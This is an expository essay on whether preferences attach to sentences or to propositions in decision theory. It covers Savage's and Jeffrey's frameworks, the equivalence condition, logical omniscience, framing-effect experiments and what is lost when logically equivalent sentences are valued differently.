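# Preferences over sentences: what follows when logically equivalent sentences can differ in value

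## Sentences, propositions and sets of worlds as objects of preference

Decision theory is the formal study of choice under uncertainty. In its standard versions, an agent's probabilities measure how strongly the agent believes that something is so, and its utilities measure how much the agent wants it to be so. An option's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

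Both kinds of number must be assigned to something. People believe that it will rain and hope that it won't, so belief and desire seem to share their objects, whatever the words after "that" stand for. The two obvious candidates are sentences and propositions. A sentence is a string of symbols in a fixed language, so "John likes Mary" and "Mary is liked by John" are two sentences. A proposition is what a sentence says, and most people would grant that these two say the same thing. In *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani (2017) asks whether logically equivalent sentences, which logic alone guarantees are true in exactly the same cases, always express one proposition. If they do, it is hard to explain how someone can firmly believe the simple sentence "John likes Mary" while doubting a convoluted claim that logic makes equivalent to it.

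Decision theorists have mostly held that logically equivalent sentences must have the same value, and have accepted the difficulty this creates. They model a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. Logically equivalent sentences then correspond to the same set, which has one probability and one value, so the agent must believe and value the sentences equally. We can call this requirement the equivalence condition. Theorists often leave it unstated because it follows from the notation. Giving it up means assigning values to sentences instead, and how much of the theory is lost depends on how much of it relied on the condition.

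### Savage's acts and states

The statistician Leonard Savage published the ancestor of most versions that economists use, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage kept three things apart. States are what the agent is uncertain about, outcomes (Savage called them consequences) are what the agent cares about, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Mahtani illustrates the layout with a choice about driving lessons:

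| | Natural ability (probability 0.8) | No natural ability (probability 0.2) |
|--|--|--|
| Take lessons | Short of money, can drive: 100 | Short of money, can't drive: 0 |
| Don't take lessons | Has money, can't drive: 40 | Has money, can't drive: 40 |

Taking lessons has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, against 40 for not taking them. In general, for an act f,

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summing over the states s.

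Savage started from a ranking of acts, without assuming probabilities or utilities, and proved that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always ranks acts by expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. Savage's theorem requires a great many preferences, because the ranking must cover every function from states to outcomes, including ones that make no causal sense. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

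The equivalence condition enters Savage's theory through the notion of a state. On the usual reading, given in Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), a state is a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. It settles every question and breaks no law of logic, so no state makes one of two equivalent sentences true and the other false. A bet that pays $10 if A and a bet that pays $10 if not-not-A therefore pay the same in every state, which makes them the same function from states to outcomes. Savage needed no axiom against preferring one bet to the other, because his model treats them as a single act, even though the agent might think they are two.

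### Jeffrey's single set of propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different framework in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms soon after. In this framework, probability and value both attach to propositions. Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition its desirability, or des for short, which measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. The agent's options are also propositions, so "I take driving lessons" has both a probability and a desirability.

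*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives one reason to do without a separate class of outcomes. Savage had given a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. But the swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. The swim is therefore itself a gamble, although Savage treated it as a final result. A practical person can often draw a workable line between gambles and results, but it is doubtful that the line holds in principle. Broome does allow that complete possible worlds might qualify as outcomes.

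Jeffrey's central principle is the averaging rule. If A and B cannot both be true, and their disjunction "A or B" has some positive probability, then

des(A ∨ B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / P(A ∨ B).

In words, the desirability of the disjunction is the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by their probabilities given that the disjunction is true. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Someone wants to win the lottery in order to travel the world. Winning and travelling has desirability 10, winning and not travelling has desirability 0, and the person is 90 per cent confident of travelling if they win. The desirability of winning is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. This is so whether the chance of winning is one in ten or one in ten million, because dividing by P(A ∨ B) cancels that chance. Without the division, every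 unlikely prospect would have a desirability close to zero merely because it is unlikely.

There are two steps in that little calculation, and it is easy to see only one. The averaging rule applies to disjunctions, and "I win" is not a disjunction. To use the rule at all, one first has to rewrite it:

Win is equivalent to (Win ∧ Travel) ∨ (Win ∧ ¬Travel).

The averaging rule gives the long sentence a desirability of 9. It is the equivalence condition that carries the 9 back to the short one. Schwarz is unusually open about this, and names the sameness of value for logical equivalents as an assumption alongside Jeffrey's rule. The same rewriting stands behind the form of the rule that people mostly use in practice. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Then

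des(A) = des(A ∧ S₁) × P(S₁ | A) + … + des(A ∧ Sₙ) × P(Sₙ | A).

This is how one calculates an option's value from the ways it might turn out. The A on the left is a different string from the long disjunction that the averaging rule applies to.

Like Savage's representation theorem, Bolker's derives numbers from preferences. It assumes a complete and suitably continuous ranking, along with two axioms. The first is a non-numerical version of averaging. If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them; if the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" ranks equally with both. The second axiom, impartiality, lets us infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose that A and B are incompatible and equally good, and that a third prospect C is incompatible with both and either better or worse than they are. If A and B are equally probable, joining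 C to each changes its value by the same amount, so the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". If one is less probable than the other, its disjunction with C is closer in value to C. The axiom requires this comparison to give the same result for every such C.

### How equivalent sentences merge

Broome presents Jeffrey's propositions as sets of worlds, but Bolker's axioms require something more abstract, an atomless Boolean algebra. A Boolean algebra is a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or", where those operations obey the laws of classical logic. It is atomless if every element except the contradiction contains a strictly smaller element that is also not the contradiction. The swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without, the swim with cramp divides again according to whether the swimmer drowns, and the division can continue without end. So no element of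 the algebra is a set containing just one world. An agent in this theory can rank prospects without ranking complete worlds, and Abram Demski has since used this to argue that agents should value events directly.

It is tempting to conclude that a theory with no worlds at the bottom must be a theory of sentences, or could easily become one. That would be a mistake. In any Boolean algebra the following hold as identities:

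A ∨ B = B ∨ A

¬¬A = A

A = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B)

The two sides of each line are one and the same element. Strings of symbols do not behave like this ("A or B" starts with a different letter from "B or A"), so before sentences can enter the algebra somebody has to merge the equivalent ones. The logicians Adolf Lindenbaum and Alfred Tarski worked out the standard way to do it. Fix a language and a background theory T, which might be pure logic or might include some axioms of mathematics. Then define

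p ~ q if and only if T proves p ↔ q

[p] = the set of all sentences q such that q ~ p

¬[p] = [¬p] and [p] ∨ [q] = [p ∨ q].

The first line defines two sentences as equivalent when T proves that each implies the other. The second groups each sentence with all its equivalents into an equivalence class. The third defines the logical operations on these classes by applying them to any member of each class. The choice of member doesn't matter, because the negations of equivalent sentences are themselves equivalent, and likewise for disjunctions. The resulting structure is the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of T, which is a Boolean algebra if T is classical. A desirability function on this algebra assigns one number to each class, and a sentence gets its value only from its class, so p ~ q guarantees des(p) = des(q) whatever the agent's preferences are.

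The construction does not mention possible worlds. Suppose that the language has infinitely many basic sentences and that T is just propositional logic. Any consistent sentence p then splits into p ∧ q and p ∧ ¬q, where q is a basic sentence that does not occur in p, so the algebra is atomless. (Bolker also requires it to contain certain infinite disjunctions, which can be added without undoing any of the merging.) This algebra is made out of sentences and has no single worlds among its elements, but it still cannot represent a preference between "A or B" and "B or A". Worlds can also be constructed from the language. Choosing either each sentence or its negation, while keeping the whole collection consistent, gives a complete and consistent description, which is what Savage meant by a state.

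Attitudes that resist this kind of merging are called hyperintensional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), Max Cresswell introduced the term in 1975 for a position in a sentence where swapping in a logical equivalent can turn a truth into a falsehood. After "It is not the case that …", any two truths can be exchanged without making the whole sentence false. After "Necessarily …", the same holds for any two sentences that are true in the same possible worlds. After "Ann believes that …", even logically equivalent sentences do not seem to be interchangeable, as Mahtani's convoluted claim suggests. The term is now used more broadly, for any concept that can distinguish things that are true in all the same possible worlds, whether or not logic alone shows that they are. In Mahtani's example, "George Orwell is an author" and "Eric Blair is an author"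 are true in the same worlds because Orwell was Blair, but logic alone doesn't show this. Preferences over sentences are hyperintensional in a very fine-grained way, since any difference in spelling is enough to allow a difference in value.

### The box and the digit

Lipman gives an example, fanciful by Lipman's own description, that makes the trouble with merging concrete. A person may take $100 or a box. The box contains f(1) dollars, and a blackboard in front of the person shows the definition of f:

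f(x) = 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and f(x) = 200 otherwise.

The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1, and holds $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. The usual economic analysis predicts that a rational person takes the box, because the person knows what f is. But hardly anyone knows this digit. Someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely faces a nine in ten chance of $200, worth $180 on average, and might sensibly take the $100 instead if they dislike risk enough.

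Savage's model cannot represent this person. The digit has the same value in every consistent state, so the box is not empty in any state, and taking it is the constant function that yields $200. Jeffrey's framework does not help if the background theory T includes enough arithmetic to compute the digit. "The digit is 1" is then in the same bundle as "1 = 2". This bundle is the contradiction, the only element that Bolker's theory leaves out of the preference ranking. Likewise, "I take the box" and "I take the box and the digit is not 1" share a bundle.

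One could weaken T. If T contains only propositional logic, "the digit is 1" is a basic sentence like "it will rain", and the agent can doubt it. This helps, but only partly, because the agent must still treat propositionally equivalent sentences alike, and checking whether two long formulas are equivalent can take a lot of computation.

Both frameworks presuppose logical omniscience, the condition of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces how it arises in the standard model of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962. In that model, an agent knows A when A is true in all the worlds that the agent's information leaves open. If A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so an agent who knows A also knows B. A logical truth is true in all worlds, so the agent knows it without having learned anything.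 Lipman makes a parallel point about Savage's states. If the axioms of set theory hold in every state and every state is consistent, then all the theorems hold in every state, and the agent is certain of them all. Avoiding this while keeping states requires admitting some inconsistent ones, and Lipman went on to prove that expected utility can still hold when such states are included. In a 1967 passage that Lipman quotes, Savage asked whether the theory could be improved on this point or whether the attempt would lead to paradox, which Savage was "inclined to believe but … unable to demonstrate".

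Omniscience excludes logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims that logic or computation already settles. Uncertainty about how a coin under a cup landed is different, because thinking can't resolve it and somebody has to lift the cup. The person in front of the blackboard already has all the information needed to work out the digit and lacks only the time or patience to do it.

For a machine the example needs a different digit, because a computer can find the 10,000th digit of √2 at once. *Records Set by y-cruncher* lists a computation of 28 trillion decimal digits of √2, which Teck Por Lim finished in June 2025 after a run of 19.4 days. To leave a machine uncertain, the box must therefore depend on a digit much further out. A mailing-list message, *reasoning under computational limitations* (Dai 1999), discusses the 100!-th digit of π, and the same position in √2 would be suitable.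 The number 100! (100 × 99 × 98 and so on down to 1) is 158 digits long, and no physical machine could write out all the digits of π or √2 that come before that position.

Dai asks what a reasoner should believe about the 100!-th digit of π, and imagines a universe of twenty people. Ten of them have the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all have the number equal to that digit. Someone wakes up there, learns that their own number is, say, 7, and has to guess the digit. Intuitively the best guess is 7, and this is correct if the person starts with equal confidence in all ten digits and is equally likely to be any of the twenty people. Eleven of the twenty have a 7 if the digit is 7, and only one does otherwise, so the probability that the digit is 7 rises from 1/10 to 11/20. The calculation uses ordinary probability theory, but nine of the ten hypotheses about the digit contradict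 arithmetic, so none of those nine could be true in any consistent state of the kind Savage used.

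## Why two equivalent sentences might be valued differently

Suppose somebody tells the person at Lipman's blackboard that the digit is not 1. The person now knows that "I take the box" and "I take $200 in cash" are equivalent, and has no reason to prefer one to the other. They valued the two differently before only because they didn't know something that arithmetic already settles. Another person might accept that two sentences are equivalent and still want one of them to be true more than the other. This person cares about the wording, or about something that comes with it, and isn't missing any information.

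An agent might value p above q because it doesn't know they are equivalent, or because it cares which sentence expresses the same content. The preference alone doesn't show which reason applies. One way to find out is to tell the agent that p and q are equivalent and ask again. If it then values them equally, the original difference came from not knowing.

For an agent whose values follow Jeffrey's theory even roughly, a short argument shows that it must go away. An agent that has learned E values p as it earlier valued p ∧ E. Here E is p ↔ q, and

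p ∧ (p ↔ q) is equivalent to p ∧ q

q ∧ (p ↔ q) is equivalent to p ∧ q.

So p and q have the same value. The agent doesn't need logical omniscience to see this. It only has to recognize these two equivalences, which anyone can check with a four-row truth table, even if the equivalence between p and q was hard to find. An agent that still prefers p to q must therefore value even very easy equivalents differently. That is a drastic departure from the standard theory, whereas failing to recognize that two sentences are equivalent is a fairly mild one.

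### One person under two names

The simplest cases of not knowing that two sentences are equivalent involve names. *Description invariance* (Fisher 2023) describes a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline and thinks little of Tully's legal defences, without realising that Cicero and Tully were the same man. The student rates Cicero's oratory above Tully's without being incoherent.

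Not knowing that two descriptions refer to the same thing doesn't always justify rating them differently, though. In another of Fisher's examples, a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. Suppose she would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one" instead of "the yellow one". She has already tried it on, and knowing the brand would add nothing to what she knows about its fit, so the higher rating is only snobbery. Fisher therefore also requires that the person think the two descriptions might refer to different things, and that the difference be one that would justify different ratings.

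Mahtani's pair of sentences about George Orwell and Eric Blair has the same structure. The sentences are necessarily equivalent, since one man could not have been someone other than himself, but they are not logically equivalent. A patient person could work out the digit of √2 just by thinking, but to learn that these sentences are equivalent, someone has to discover that Blair published as Orwell.

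Mahtani's cases affect the two standard models differently. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the Orwell sentence and the Blair sentence express the same proposition, and a rational agent can't value them differently. In the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of pure logic, they correspond to different elements, because neither logically implies the other. The cases are a good reason to doubt that sets of worlds are the objects of preference, but they don't count against the equivalence condition, which covers only logically equivalent sentences.

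Names can also cause trouble for the ex ante Pareto principle, according to which an action that offers everyone better prospects than another is morally better. Mahtani argues that they leave the principle incompletely defined. Suppose a coin toss has put Ann in one of two hospital rooms and Bea in the other. The staff don't know who is where, so they call the patient on the left Lefty and the patient on the right Righty. One plan cures Lefty and does nothing for Righty. Another gives each patient a 40 per cent chance of a cure. Under the names "Ann" and "Bea", the first plan gives each patient a 50 per cent chance, so it is better for both. Under "Lefty" and "Righty", it is better for one and worse for the other. Whether the principle applies therefore depends on which names we use for the same two people.

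### Surgery, radiation and insurance

The best-known experiment on wording comes from medicine. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Different groups saw the statistics in different forms. Some read how many people out of 100 would live, others how many would die:

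| | Surgery | Radiation |
|--|--|--|
| Survival wording | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five |
| Mortality wording | 10 die during or just after treatment, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five | None die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year, 78 by the end of five |

Only 18 per cent chose radiation after reading the survival wording, compared with 44 per cent after the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, explain the gap by saying that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90 per cent to 100. The effect was at least as large among experienced physicians as among patients.

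Whether the two rows of the table are logically equivalent depends on the background theory. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, model the experiment in a simple formal language with one basic sentence for "k out of 100 people live" and another for "k out of 100 people die". Options in their theory are also strings, programs of the form "if t then a else b", and the agent's states are derived rather than assumed. Nothing in the language connects living with dying, so an agent may prefer surgery under the survival wording but not under the mortality wording without violating the theory's axioms on preference. A more sophisticated agent has an extra axiom, that k people live if and only if 100 − k die. For this agent, the two wordings pick out the same states, so it must value them equally. Adding the axiom is a formal version of informing the agent and asking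 again. The theory can therefore represent an agent that doesn't know the wordings are equivalent, but not one that knows and still values them differently, at least while its states obey ordinary logic.

In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993), consumers said they would pay more for a hypothetical policy covering hospitalisation for "any disease or accident" than for one covering hospitalisation "for any reason". The two policies aren't quite equivalent, because "any reason" includes a few things, such as childbirth, that are neither diseases nor accidents. The respondents therefore offered more money for slightly less cover.

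Replacing "any reason" with a list of reasons is much like replacing "I win" with "I win and travel, or I win and don't travel". Jeffrey's theory requires that such a replacement not change value, but it did change these consumers' valuations.

### Probabilities of descriptions

One explanation for the insurance result is that the list changed what people believed. Being told of diseases and accidents may have made a hospital stay seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory of probability judgement around effects of this kind. People in their theory attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can have different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as against B is

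P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A is a general description and "A₁ or A₂" spells out the same event, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ ∨ A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂).

"Death by accident" has no more support than "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", and usually has less. Tversky and Koehler use the term "unpacking" for replacing the short description with the long one.

The formula implies that P(A, B) and P(B, A) add up to 1. With three or more possibilities the total can be higher, because people judge each one against a vague "anything else" rather than a list of the alternatives. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested both predictions on the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv judged the probability of one of four prognoses. The average answers were 14 per cent for dying in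 hospital, 26 for surviving the stay but dying within a year, 55 for living between one and ten years, and 69 for living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, but the figures add up to 164 per cent. When medical students in Toronto judged the same patient, half of them estimating his chance of surviving the hospital stay and half his chance of dying during it, the averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99, almost exactly the 100 that the theory predicts.

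Another of their experiments shows how such beliefs affect values. Physicians at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put 50 per cent on the last. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diseases, and they gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. A treatment worth 100 if the patient has neither gastroenteritis nor an ectopic pregnancy, and nothing otherwise, would have an expected value of 50 with the short list and 69 with the long one. The two groups could therefore value the treatment differently even if they wanted the same things for the patient. Redelmeier and colleagues treat the difference as an error, partly of memory and partly of attention, and advise doctors to unpack broad categories deliberately. This advice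 is for people who don't know, or have momentarily forgotten, what a category includes.

### Asking again

Tversky and Kahneman hold that if a person would recognise two descriptions as the same problem on reflection, they should choose the same way in both, even if they haven't reflected. Fisher cites three studies from the 1990s in which people who saw both wordings mostly gave them the same answer. *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez 2022) defends some framing effects but agrees that subjects in the classic experiments tend to back-pedal once somebody points the effect out. On this evidence, most of the classic effects occur because people don't realise that the two descriptions are equivalent.

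People make their answers more consistent when they see both wordings, but many apparently don't think they have to. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report recent findings that participants often don't think it unreasonable to respond differently to different wordings, and that arguments for and against invariance barely change their views.

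The test itself also has a problem, because showing people both wordings can change more than their knowledge of the equivalence. Fisher discusses experiments in which people rate a basketball player higher when told that he "made 40 per cent of his shots" than when told that he "missed 60 per cent". Perhaps they read the numbers as minimums, so that he made at least 40 per cent or missed at least 60 per cent. The descriptions would then differ in meaning, and the first would be more favourable. Seeing both together may prompt people to read the numbers as exact. If so, the fact that they then rate him equally doesn't show that their earlier ratings were confused. Fisher admits that this is speculative, and other experiments suggest that reading numbers as minimums can't explain all framing effects.

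Even if everyone reads the numbers as exact, the speaker's choice of words is evidence about the player. Speakers tend to say "made" when a player has done well compared with others, and listeners notice this. Fisher concludes that it can be rational to rate the player higher on hearing "made", as do McKenzie and colleagues. This is also compatible with the equivalence condition, because the listener has learned more than the content of the sentence. "The coach said that he made 40 per cent" and "the coach said that he missed 60 per cent" are not equivalent, even if the coach's two statements have the same content.

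McKenzie and colleagues offer another explanation that requires neither ignorance nor hidden information. A person's values may be too vague to rank every pair of options. Suppose someone thinks quality matters between two and three times as much as style, and must choose between an item that scores 5 on both and one that scores 4 on quality and 7.5 on style. With a weight of two on quality, the totals are 15 and 15.5. With a weight of three, they are 20 and 19.5. The person's values don't rank the two items, so if the wording tips the choice, neither choice is a mistake. But the wording hasn't made either item more valuable, so the case doesn't support valuing sentences.

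### Agamemnon at Aulis

This leaves people who know the sentences are equivalent, understand both wordings in the same way, and still value them differently. Tversky and Kahneman think these people are not rational. Of the four principles they list behind expected utility theory, they regard two as essential to a normative theory. Invariance requires that redescribing a problem not change the choice, and dominance requires choosing an option that is better in some state and at least as good in all the rest. They also show how violating invariance can lead to violating dominance. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most took a sure $240 over a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and most took a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73 per cent who did both ended up with a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite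 pair of choices offers a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When people see the sums already added up, they always pick the better pair.

This is a strong argument against ignoring equivalences, but the respondents were surprised to learn what they had done. They didn't know. Bermúdez's examples involve people who do know, and the main one is Agamemnon. In Aeschylus's play the Greek fleet lies becalmed on its way to Troy, and Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis or abandon the expedition. Bermúdez attributes these two preferences to him:

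Following Artemis's Will is better than Failing his Ships and People.

Failing his Ships and People is better than Murdering his Daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same deed, yet he values it differently under the two descriptions. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and argues that they can be rational. A reason that is obvious in one frame may be very hard to see in another. Somebody facing a hard decision ought to be sensitive to all the reasons, so they need to consider it in several frames, and doing this well may leave them with conflicting preferences. The philosopher Frederic Schick, whom McKenzie and colleagues also cite on conflicts of value, had argued in the 1990s that people act on how they understand a situation as well as on what they believe and want. On this view, someone may want a thing under one understanding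 of it and not under another.

Agamemnon's two descriptions are not logically equivalent. They apply to the same deed only because of what Artemis has demanded. Bermúdez could therefore be right about Agamemnon without there being any reason to value "A or B" above "B or A". Jeffrey's theory still requires Agamemnon's two descriptions to have the same desirability if he is certain that he will do both or neither, because the argument about learning p ↔ q doesn't depend on the equivalence being logical.

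### Whether the outcomes were ever the same

An obvious defense of Agamemnon is that he is not comparing one outcome with itself. The two descriptions draw attention to different reasons, so he values the sacrifice seen as obedience differently from the sacrifice seen as murder. Bermúdez defends him this way and calls the objects of preference "framed outcomes". If we write o for the sacrifice, F₁ for seeing it as obedience and F₂ for seeing it as murder, Agamemnon prefers F₁(o) to failing his people and prefers failing his people to F₂(o). These preferences do not form a cycle, because F₁(o) and F₂(o) are different objects.

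But then it is hard to see what remains of the challenge to the standard theory. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects [sic], and the extensionality principle* (2022) makes a good point in reply to Bermúdez: if frames are among the objects of choice, we can accept rational framing effects and keep invariance as well. "Iphigenia dies and I see it as obedience" and "Iphigenia dies and I see it as murder" are true in different possible worlds, so the standard theory can represent each as a set of worlds and give them different values.

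This defence can excuse almost anything. Someone with a plain cycle of preferences could also claim to see each option differently every time it came up. The defence therefore needs a rule limiting which differences count. The natural rule is close to Fisher's, that a difference counts only if it could justify a different evaluation, which a mere change of spelling could not.

Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon can't confine his preferences to framed outcomes, since he knows that both frames describe one outcome. This seems right, at least for someone who has to act. Agamemnon can't obey without committing the murder, so valuing the order differently under each frame doesn't settle whether he should give it.

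Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, suggest that Bermúdez has confused preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying Artemis is worth +60, killing Iphigenia −80, and failing the fleet −40. Agamemnon prefers the sacrifice to failing the fleet if he considers only the obedience, and prefers failing the fleet if he considers only the killing. Neither preference is about the whole outcome of the sacrifice, which is worth 60 − 80 = −20 and so is better than −40. He may find it agonising to add the values, and may be unable to if they are too unlike each other. His preferences would then be incomplete, a problem standard theorists already know about.

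So the appeal to different reasons gives up sentence-level value instead of saving it. Bermúdez more or less accepts this, and denies that people choose between descriptions as pieces of language. Reasons also don't correspond one to one with sentences. "A or B" and "B or A" bring the same reasons to mind, so the defence gives no ground for valuing them differently. And a single sentence can bring different reasons to mind on different days, which would give it two values. The defence supports valuing something coarser than a sentence and finer than a set of worlds, which logicians have tried to capture by adding a topic or a question to a sentence's content.

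### Utilities for words

Some economists attach utility to language directly. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review experiments in which wording affects players' choices even though the players know exactly how much money each action brings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can turn the proposal down, leaving both with nothing. People turn down more offers when the experimenters call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, a player chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal division with a larger total. More players choose the larger total when it is labelled "more generous", and more choose the equal division when it is labelled "more fair". Capraro and colleagues conclude that no utility function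 defined only on payoffs can fit such behaviour, and that economists should let utility depend on how people describe their actions.

These players know the payoffs, so this looks like better evidence of caring than the cancer study, but it is still not evidence of caring about strings. Several of the experimenters found that the labels worked by changing what people thought was right, and Capraro and colleagues themselves suggest reading the utility of a sentence as the moral value of the action it describes. A label can also suggest how the other players will behave. More people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma called "the community game" than in the same one called "the Wall Street game", and it is reasonable to expect more cooperation from people who believe they are playing the community game. Some of these effects are also uncertain. In some experiments people were more generous when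 the task was to take money from someone than when it was to give it, but other researchers failed to reproduce this.

The review's closest example of a preference for notation is the hundredth anniversary, which people treat as special only because we count in tens. People know this and celebrate anyway. But a couple who have ordered a cake for their town's hundredth anniversary won't cancel it if someone points out that a hundred is four times twenty-five. They value the occasion partly because of how we write numbers, but they value it equally under both descriptions.

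## How the desirability formula behaves when equivalents are kept apart

An agent's probabilities and desirabilities now belong to sentences, whether the agent cares about wording or just hasn't noticed an equivalence. A little algebra shows how much of Jeffrey's theory still works for such an agent, and the result is quite different for probability and desirability.

### Probability treats equivalents alike

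Logicians often assign probabilities to sentences directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives axioms for a language with a countable stock of basic sentences (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), in which every other sentence is a finite string built with "not", "and" and "or". A tautology is a sentence that is true as a matter of logic alone. The axioms are

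P(φ) ≥ 0

P(φ) = 1 if φ is a tautology

P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) if φ and ψ are logically incompatible.

None of these lines mentions equivalence, but together they give equivalent sentences the same probability. Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent. Then φ and ¬ψ cannot both be true and cannot both be false, so they are incompatible and their disjunction is a tautology. The same goes for ψ and ¬ψ. Therefore

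P(φ) + P(¬ψ) = 1

P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1,

and P(φ) = P(ψ).

The proof relies on the second axiom, which gives probability 1 to every tautology, including those too long for anyone to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the axioms use the notions of tautology and incompatibility, so in this sense probability theory presupposes classical logic. An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences instead of sets of worlds therefore distinguishes equivalent sentences, but it is still certain about logic and always equally confident in equivalent sentences.

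### Averaging covers only disjunctions

Suppose desirability attaches to sentences of positive probability and Jeffrey's averaging rule still holds. The rule applies only to sentences of the form "A or B", where A and B are incompatible. Neither p nor ¬¬p has that form, so an agent can set des(p) = 1 and des(¬¬p) = 100 without breaking the rule.

The rule allows almost any assignment of values. Given any probabilities that obey the axioms, we can choose any values for basic sentences, negations, conjunctions, and disjunctions whose sides are compatible. We then go through the remaining disjunctions from shortest to longest, giving each the average of its sides and ignoring any side with probability zero. The rule never assigns a sentence two different values, because each sentence has only one main connective. Notation also affects which sentences the rule constrains. Some logic textbooks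 treat "A ∨ B" as an abbreviation of "¬(¬A ∧ ¬B)", and then the rule constrains that negation, which it would otherwise leave free.

Suppose that P(A ∧ B) = P(A ∧ ¬B) = 0.3, and that these two conjunctions have desirabilities 10 and 2. Then

des((A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B)) = (0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.6 = 6.

Suppose "(A and B) or (A and not B)" is worth 6. In Jeffrey's theory A would also be worth 6, because the two sentences are logically equivalent. If equivalent sentences can differ in value, the agent may value A at 5, since A is not written as a disjunction and the averaging rule doesn't fix its value. The agent then prefers an alternative worth 5.5 to A, but prefers the disjunction to that alternative. A trader might exploit these preferences, but they don't violate the averaging rule.

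### Splitting an option in different ways

Jeffrey's theory is useful in practice largely because it lets one divide an option into cases however one likes. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance, meaning that the weighted average is the same whichever list of mutually exclusive and exhaustive cases one uses. Partition invariance no longer holds for an agent who assigns values to sentences.

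When logically equivalent sentences can differ in value, the choice the formula recommends can depend on how an option is divided into cases. In an example from Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), someone with an appointment can walk, which is worth −1 because they will be a little late, or take the bus, which is worth 1 if traffic is light and −2 if it is heavy. If heavy traffic has a probability of one half, the bus is worth −0.5, so they should take it. To extend Bradley's example, suppose they divide the bus journey by the weather instead. Rain also has a probability of one half, and they value taking the bus at −2 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't. The bus is then worth −1.5, so they should walk.

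In Jeffrey's theory, nobody can coherently hold all these values. Both two-way divisions break down into the same four cases, such as heavy traffic with rain. Both averages therefore use the same four numbers with the same weights, so at least one of the person's values must be wrong. But every step of this argument replaces a sentence with an equivalent one. If the person can value equivalents differently, the two averages can differ without either being wrong, and "I take the bus" can have a third value that matches neither. The values alone then no longer settle whether to take the bus, because the answer depends on how the person describes that option.

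Bradley argues that people should be free to describe a decision in whatever way helps them, and that the solution shouldn't depend on their description. A description with too few features may leave out something important, while one with too many may take longer to evaluate than the decision is worth. Joyce goes further and says that every reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant, since people never divide their options finely enough to settle everything they care about. Savage's formula is not partition invariant. It is sure to give the right answer only in what Savage called a grand-world decision, where each outcome settles everything that matters to the agent.

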